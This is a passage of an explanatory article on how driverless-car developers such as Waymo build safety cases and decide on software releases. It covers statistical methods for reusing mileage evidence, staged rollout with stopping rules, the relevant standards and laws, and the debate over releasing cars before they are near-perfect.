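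Waymo has one team write the safety case and others run the tests. Experts on each method check that the writers have described it correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This should help catch honest mistakes, but all of these people work for Waymo. An outside reviewer with access to the raw logs would have less reason to want the system released.

*Assurance 2.0*, a newer approach that Salako and Muhammad describe, requires developers to address defeaters explicitly. Developers could go further and write down, before testing, which results would defeat the claim. They could then publish every defeater they looked for, including those that forced them to change the car or the claim.

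A careful safety case can still be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly assessments made before operation can fail. If one in 20 comparable safety cases had turned out to be wrong, an assessor would need a special reason to be more than 95% confident that the next one was right, however low the failure rate calculated in it.

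### How Waymo decides on a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves new software. It distinguishes predictions made before release from crash statistics gathered afterwards. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is one of those statistics. It can confirm earlier predictions, but it was measured on software that Waymo had already released, so it can't by itself justify releasing the next version.

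Before release, Waymo assesses twelve criteria. One compares the predicted collision rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark. The prediction is based on real and simulated collisions and near misses. Another criterion compares the system with the model of an attentive driver. Others cover cybersecurity, equipment faults, blocked traffic, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo can also set a target for the share of encounters in which the system obeys a traffic rule, which is the kind of figure needed to support the school-bus claim. It also tracks how often new kinds of scenario with a high potential for injury appear.

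Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation. The person responsible for each method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides on release. The board doesn't combine the criteria into one number, and Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total is not currently achievable. They add that a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases.

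This leaves a lot to judgement, and the paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't check how close a release came to failing. Waymo (2025) also acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to build the case for release. Waymo had already described these criteria when it released the August 2025 software that led its cars to pass school buses, and the process, at least as Waymo then applied it, did not catch that fault.

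The board also decides how to release the software. It can introduce a version gradually, exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, and divide the allowed miles among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. Under a cap of 100,000 miles, even a version with ten times that rate would be expected to have only about 0.2 such crashes.

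Gradual release limits harm better than it reveals rare faults. The known school-bus violations under the August release occurred very roughly once per million miles. If Waymo had put that release on 5% of its cars for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles. At that rate, there was a 67% chance that they would have committed no such violation.

### New software or a new city

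Miles driven before a change to the system are still relevant, but less than they were, so it is usually wrong to count all of them or none. Zhao and colleagues use their conservative method to calculate how much those miles still count.

Suppose the cars have driven $n_A$ miles without a death in city A, and the developer wants to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers in city B. An assessor starts with confidence $\theta$ that the cars in A are 100 times safer than human drivers, and confidence $\phi$ that they are no worse in B than in A. A sceptic then arranges the remaining probabilities as unfavourably as these beliefs allow. After $n_B$ miles in B without a death, the odds in favour of the claim are approximately

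$$\frac{\phi+\theta-1}{(1-\theta)\,e^{-pn_A}+(1-\phi)}\;e^{pn_B} ,$$

where $p$ is the human death rate per mile. The denominator contains two doubts. The first is that the cars may be unsafe in both cities, and miles in A reduce it. The second is that they may be safe in A but not in B, and only miles in B can reduce that.

When $\theta$ is 90%, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence in city A. The table shows how many more miles the cars need in city B.

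| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the new city therefore adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 90% confidence, the formula implies that the developer needs at least 80 million miles in B, however many the cars have driven in A. An extremely long record in A can increase the requirement, because it supports the sceptic's claim that the cars are nearly perfect in A but B is different. With these figures, that effect matters only after billions of miles in A.

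The 80% case requires more miles in B than the cars needed in A because the assessor had a direct 90% belief about A, but for B has only the belief that it is no worse than A. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lets the assessor hold a direct belief about both settings. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. There, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

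A developer who believes the new version is "no worse" overall can miss a scenario in which it is much worse, as Waymo's August release was around school buses. The developer can avoid this by asking what changed in each scenario. In a new city, the old conditional failure probabilities remain useful for scenarios that look the same there. After a software update, the 3,750 simulated bus encounters are easy to repeat, and the 1,500 answers from remote workers still count if the new software sends them the same questions in the same situations.

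### Falling rates of human takeover

During supervised testing, a human driver takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. These takeovers usually become rarer as the software improves. In their earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues modelled this trend using 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and found that the models could help to plan future testing. But they reject using the trend to show that a car is safe without a driver.

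The takeover rate depends on the driver as well as the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets into ten dangerous situations per 10,000 miles and the driver takes over in nine. After an update, it gets into only six, but the driver has come to trust it and takes over in three. Takeovers have fallen by two-thirds, while the number of dangerous situations in which the driver doesn't take over has tripled. Drivers also take over when they don't need to, and some dangerous situations go unnoticed because no harm results.

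The other reason is that an update can make the car worse even when the overall trend in failures is falling. The prediction that matters for release is for the newest version, and a model fitted to earlier versions won't show that the latest update did this. The developer would find out only when failures came sooner than expected.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a safety argument could use such a trend as a source of the assessor's initial belief. The developer would first have to remove needless takeovers from the data and add the dangerous situations that drivers missed. It would also have to show that the model was correct about 99% of the time when it gave 99% confidence. Researchers have rarely checked this.

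### Release as a series of limited bets

If a developer can't prove that a car is safe before release, it can start with a small amount of driving and expand only if that goes well. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly the developer may expand. They use the probability of getting through the next stage without a mishap, rather than whether the failure rate is below some limit.

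Let $P$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose it has driven some distance without a mishap, and the next stage is $k$ times as long. If it does have faults, let $x$ be the chance that it would have got through the past distance anyway. The chance of a mishap in the next stage is then at most

$$\max_{0\le x\le 1}\;\frac{(1-P)\,(x-x^{1+k})}{P+(1-P)\,x} .$$

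A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case is a failure rate in between. If $P$ is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as the record, the worst case occurs when $x$ is about 0.7 and gives a 6% chance of a mishap.

Before the first stage there is no record, so the only guarantee comes from the initial belief, and the chance of a mishap could be as high as $1-P$. The table shows the initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of completing each later stage without a mishap.

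| Length of the next stage, relative to all driving so far | Initial confidence needed | Largest possible risk in the first stage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 times | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | 82% | 18% |
| 5 times | 92% | 8% |
| 100 times | 95% | 5% |

A developer with 82% initial confidence that its system has no faults could therefore keep doubling the total distance, with at most a 5% chance of a mishap at each later stage, but it would first have to accept a risk of up to 18%. The risk across all stages together is also at most 18%, because a system without faults never fails.

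A complex road car is unlikely to be entirely free of faults, so for early testing Bishop and colleagues instead use a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the planned distance. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of avoiding a mishap. The next stage can then be three times as long as all the driving so far. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a second month, then nine for a third. After those 13 car-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

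The allowance is calculated in miles or car-months, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and an allowance of five times the past distance lasts only $\sqrt{6}-1$, or 1.45, times as long as the fleet has already operated. A fleet that has operated for five years would use up this allowance in another 7.2 years, or in 4.5 years if the company quadrupled production at that point.

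Koopman's *SCSC Talk* (2022) objects that this way of building confidence exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer initially believes the system is probably perfect. He makes the same objection to introducing software updates in phases, and proposes basing expansion on the strength of the safety case instead of the miles driven. Bishop and colleagues' table supports part of his criticism. If 20 companies each start with a justified 90% confidence, about two will have dangerous faults, and people on the road will be exposed to those faults before they are found. But a safety case made before any driverless operation also has to rely on beliefs that only operation can confirm, so the first stage can't be free of risk.

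The developer can make that stage less harmful. In supervised trials, a human driver can prevent many crashes, though the miles are then evidence about the car and driver together. Next, the car can drive alone in a small area, perhaps staying off the roads when children travel to school. The developer can then add more streets, hours and weather conditions.

The company should set a stopping rule before each stage, because after a crash it will be tempted to call it bad luck. Suppose the first stage is a million driverless miles, and the company will stop it early if the cars have three injury crashes. Human drivers would average 3.77 injury crashes over that distance, by Waymo's benchmark. A car 80% safer than human drivers would trigger the rule only 4% of the time, while a car twice as dangerous as human drivers would trigger it 98% of the time.

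Crashes accumulate too slowly for crash counts to be the only rule. The developer could also keep its cars from driving near schools after any illegal pass of a school bus, until engineers have found the cause and tested a repair. In Bishop and colleagues' basic model, one mishap removes all confidence in future operation. That is sensible for a small first trial, but not for a large fleet, which will have some crashes even if it is acceptably safe. The model also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, so after an update the developer needs separate evidence that safety has not worsened.

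### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws require different kinds of evidence, and none sets a maximum failure rate for a scenario such as encountering a stopped school bus.

| Standard or law | Evidence it calls for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case, updated with evidence from operation | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and tests showing that risk is acceptable when the system works as designed but its abilities fall short | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 |
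| ISO 34502 | Tests on scenarios derived from a systematic search for risk factors | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring in use | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence that the vehicle meets safety principles set by the government | Passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

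UL 4600 has the broadest scope, because it covers the whole argument for release. Under ISO 21448, which is more specific, the developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and then a validation target, such as a number of miles without a failure, to show that the car meets the criterion. ISO 34502 helps developers choose scenarios, but a developer whose car passes every test on a list still has to show how those tests relate to real traffic. A company could use all three standards for the same car.

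The UN regulation and the British Act also require a government decision. Countries that apply the UN regulation approve a vehicle before sale, so an authority has to examine the manufacturer's evidence. The British Act requires safety principles designed to make roads safer overall and to meet the careful and competent driver standard. The government still has to turn these requirements into tests and thresholds. The United States has no comparable federal approval before release. In 2021, Waymo proposed that manufacturers start by certifying their own safety cases.

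Other industries also differ in how much statistical evidence they require. Bishop and colleagues write that Western aviation regulators accept proof that the developer followed demanding engineering practices, and don't ask for a failure probability for software faults. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good engineering and independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach seems better suited to driverless cars, because engineers can't verify machine-learning software as thoroughly as conventional code.

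### Whether to release early

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves argue against waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect. They compare releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they model, early release saves more lives, because people start to benefit sooner and the cars keep improving.

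In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars that drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year. Waiting ten years for something better would lead to 4,000 more deaths, unless the better cars later saved enough additional lives to offset them.

But nobody could confirm a 10% reduction in deaths before release, because by Kalra and Paddock's formula that would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who adopted the 10% threshold would be acting on a prediction, and if the cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous, they would kill 400 more people a year. Harm could also shift to pedestrians. And a serious crash could turn the public against later, safer cars, an effect that is hard to include in such a model.

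The dispute matters more for a new company, for freeways or for a snowy city, where nobody knows the size of any advantage over human drivers, than for Waymo's service on surface streets, where the reduction in injuries is large and well documented. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over the first 10 million miles of such a new service. Cars that were 20% safer would prevent about 8 of these crashes, and cars that were twice as dangerous would add 38. If these were the only two possibilities, and the service drove all 10 million miles, releasing it would reduce the expected number of injury crashes only if the chance that the cars were safer was above 83%.

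A stopping rule reduces the harm done if the car is dangerous. If the rule takes the car off the road after three injury crashes, a car twice as dangerous as human drivers would be stopped after an average of 400,000 miles, having caused about 1.5 more injury crashes than human drivers would over that distance. But the same rule would stop a car 20% safer than human drivers 58% of the time in its first million miles. A regulator who wants modestly safer cars to stay on the road and save lives therefore has to set a looser rule and accept more injuries when the developer's prediction is wrong.
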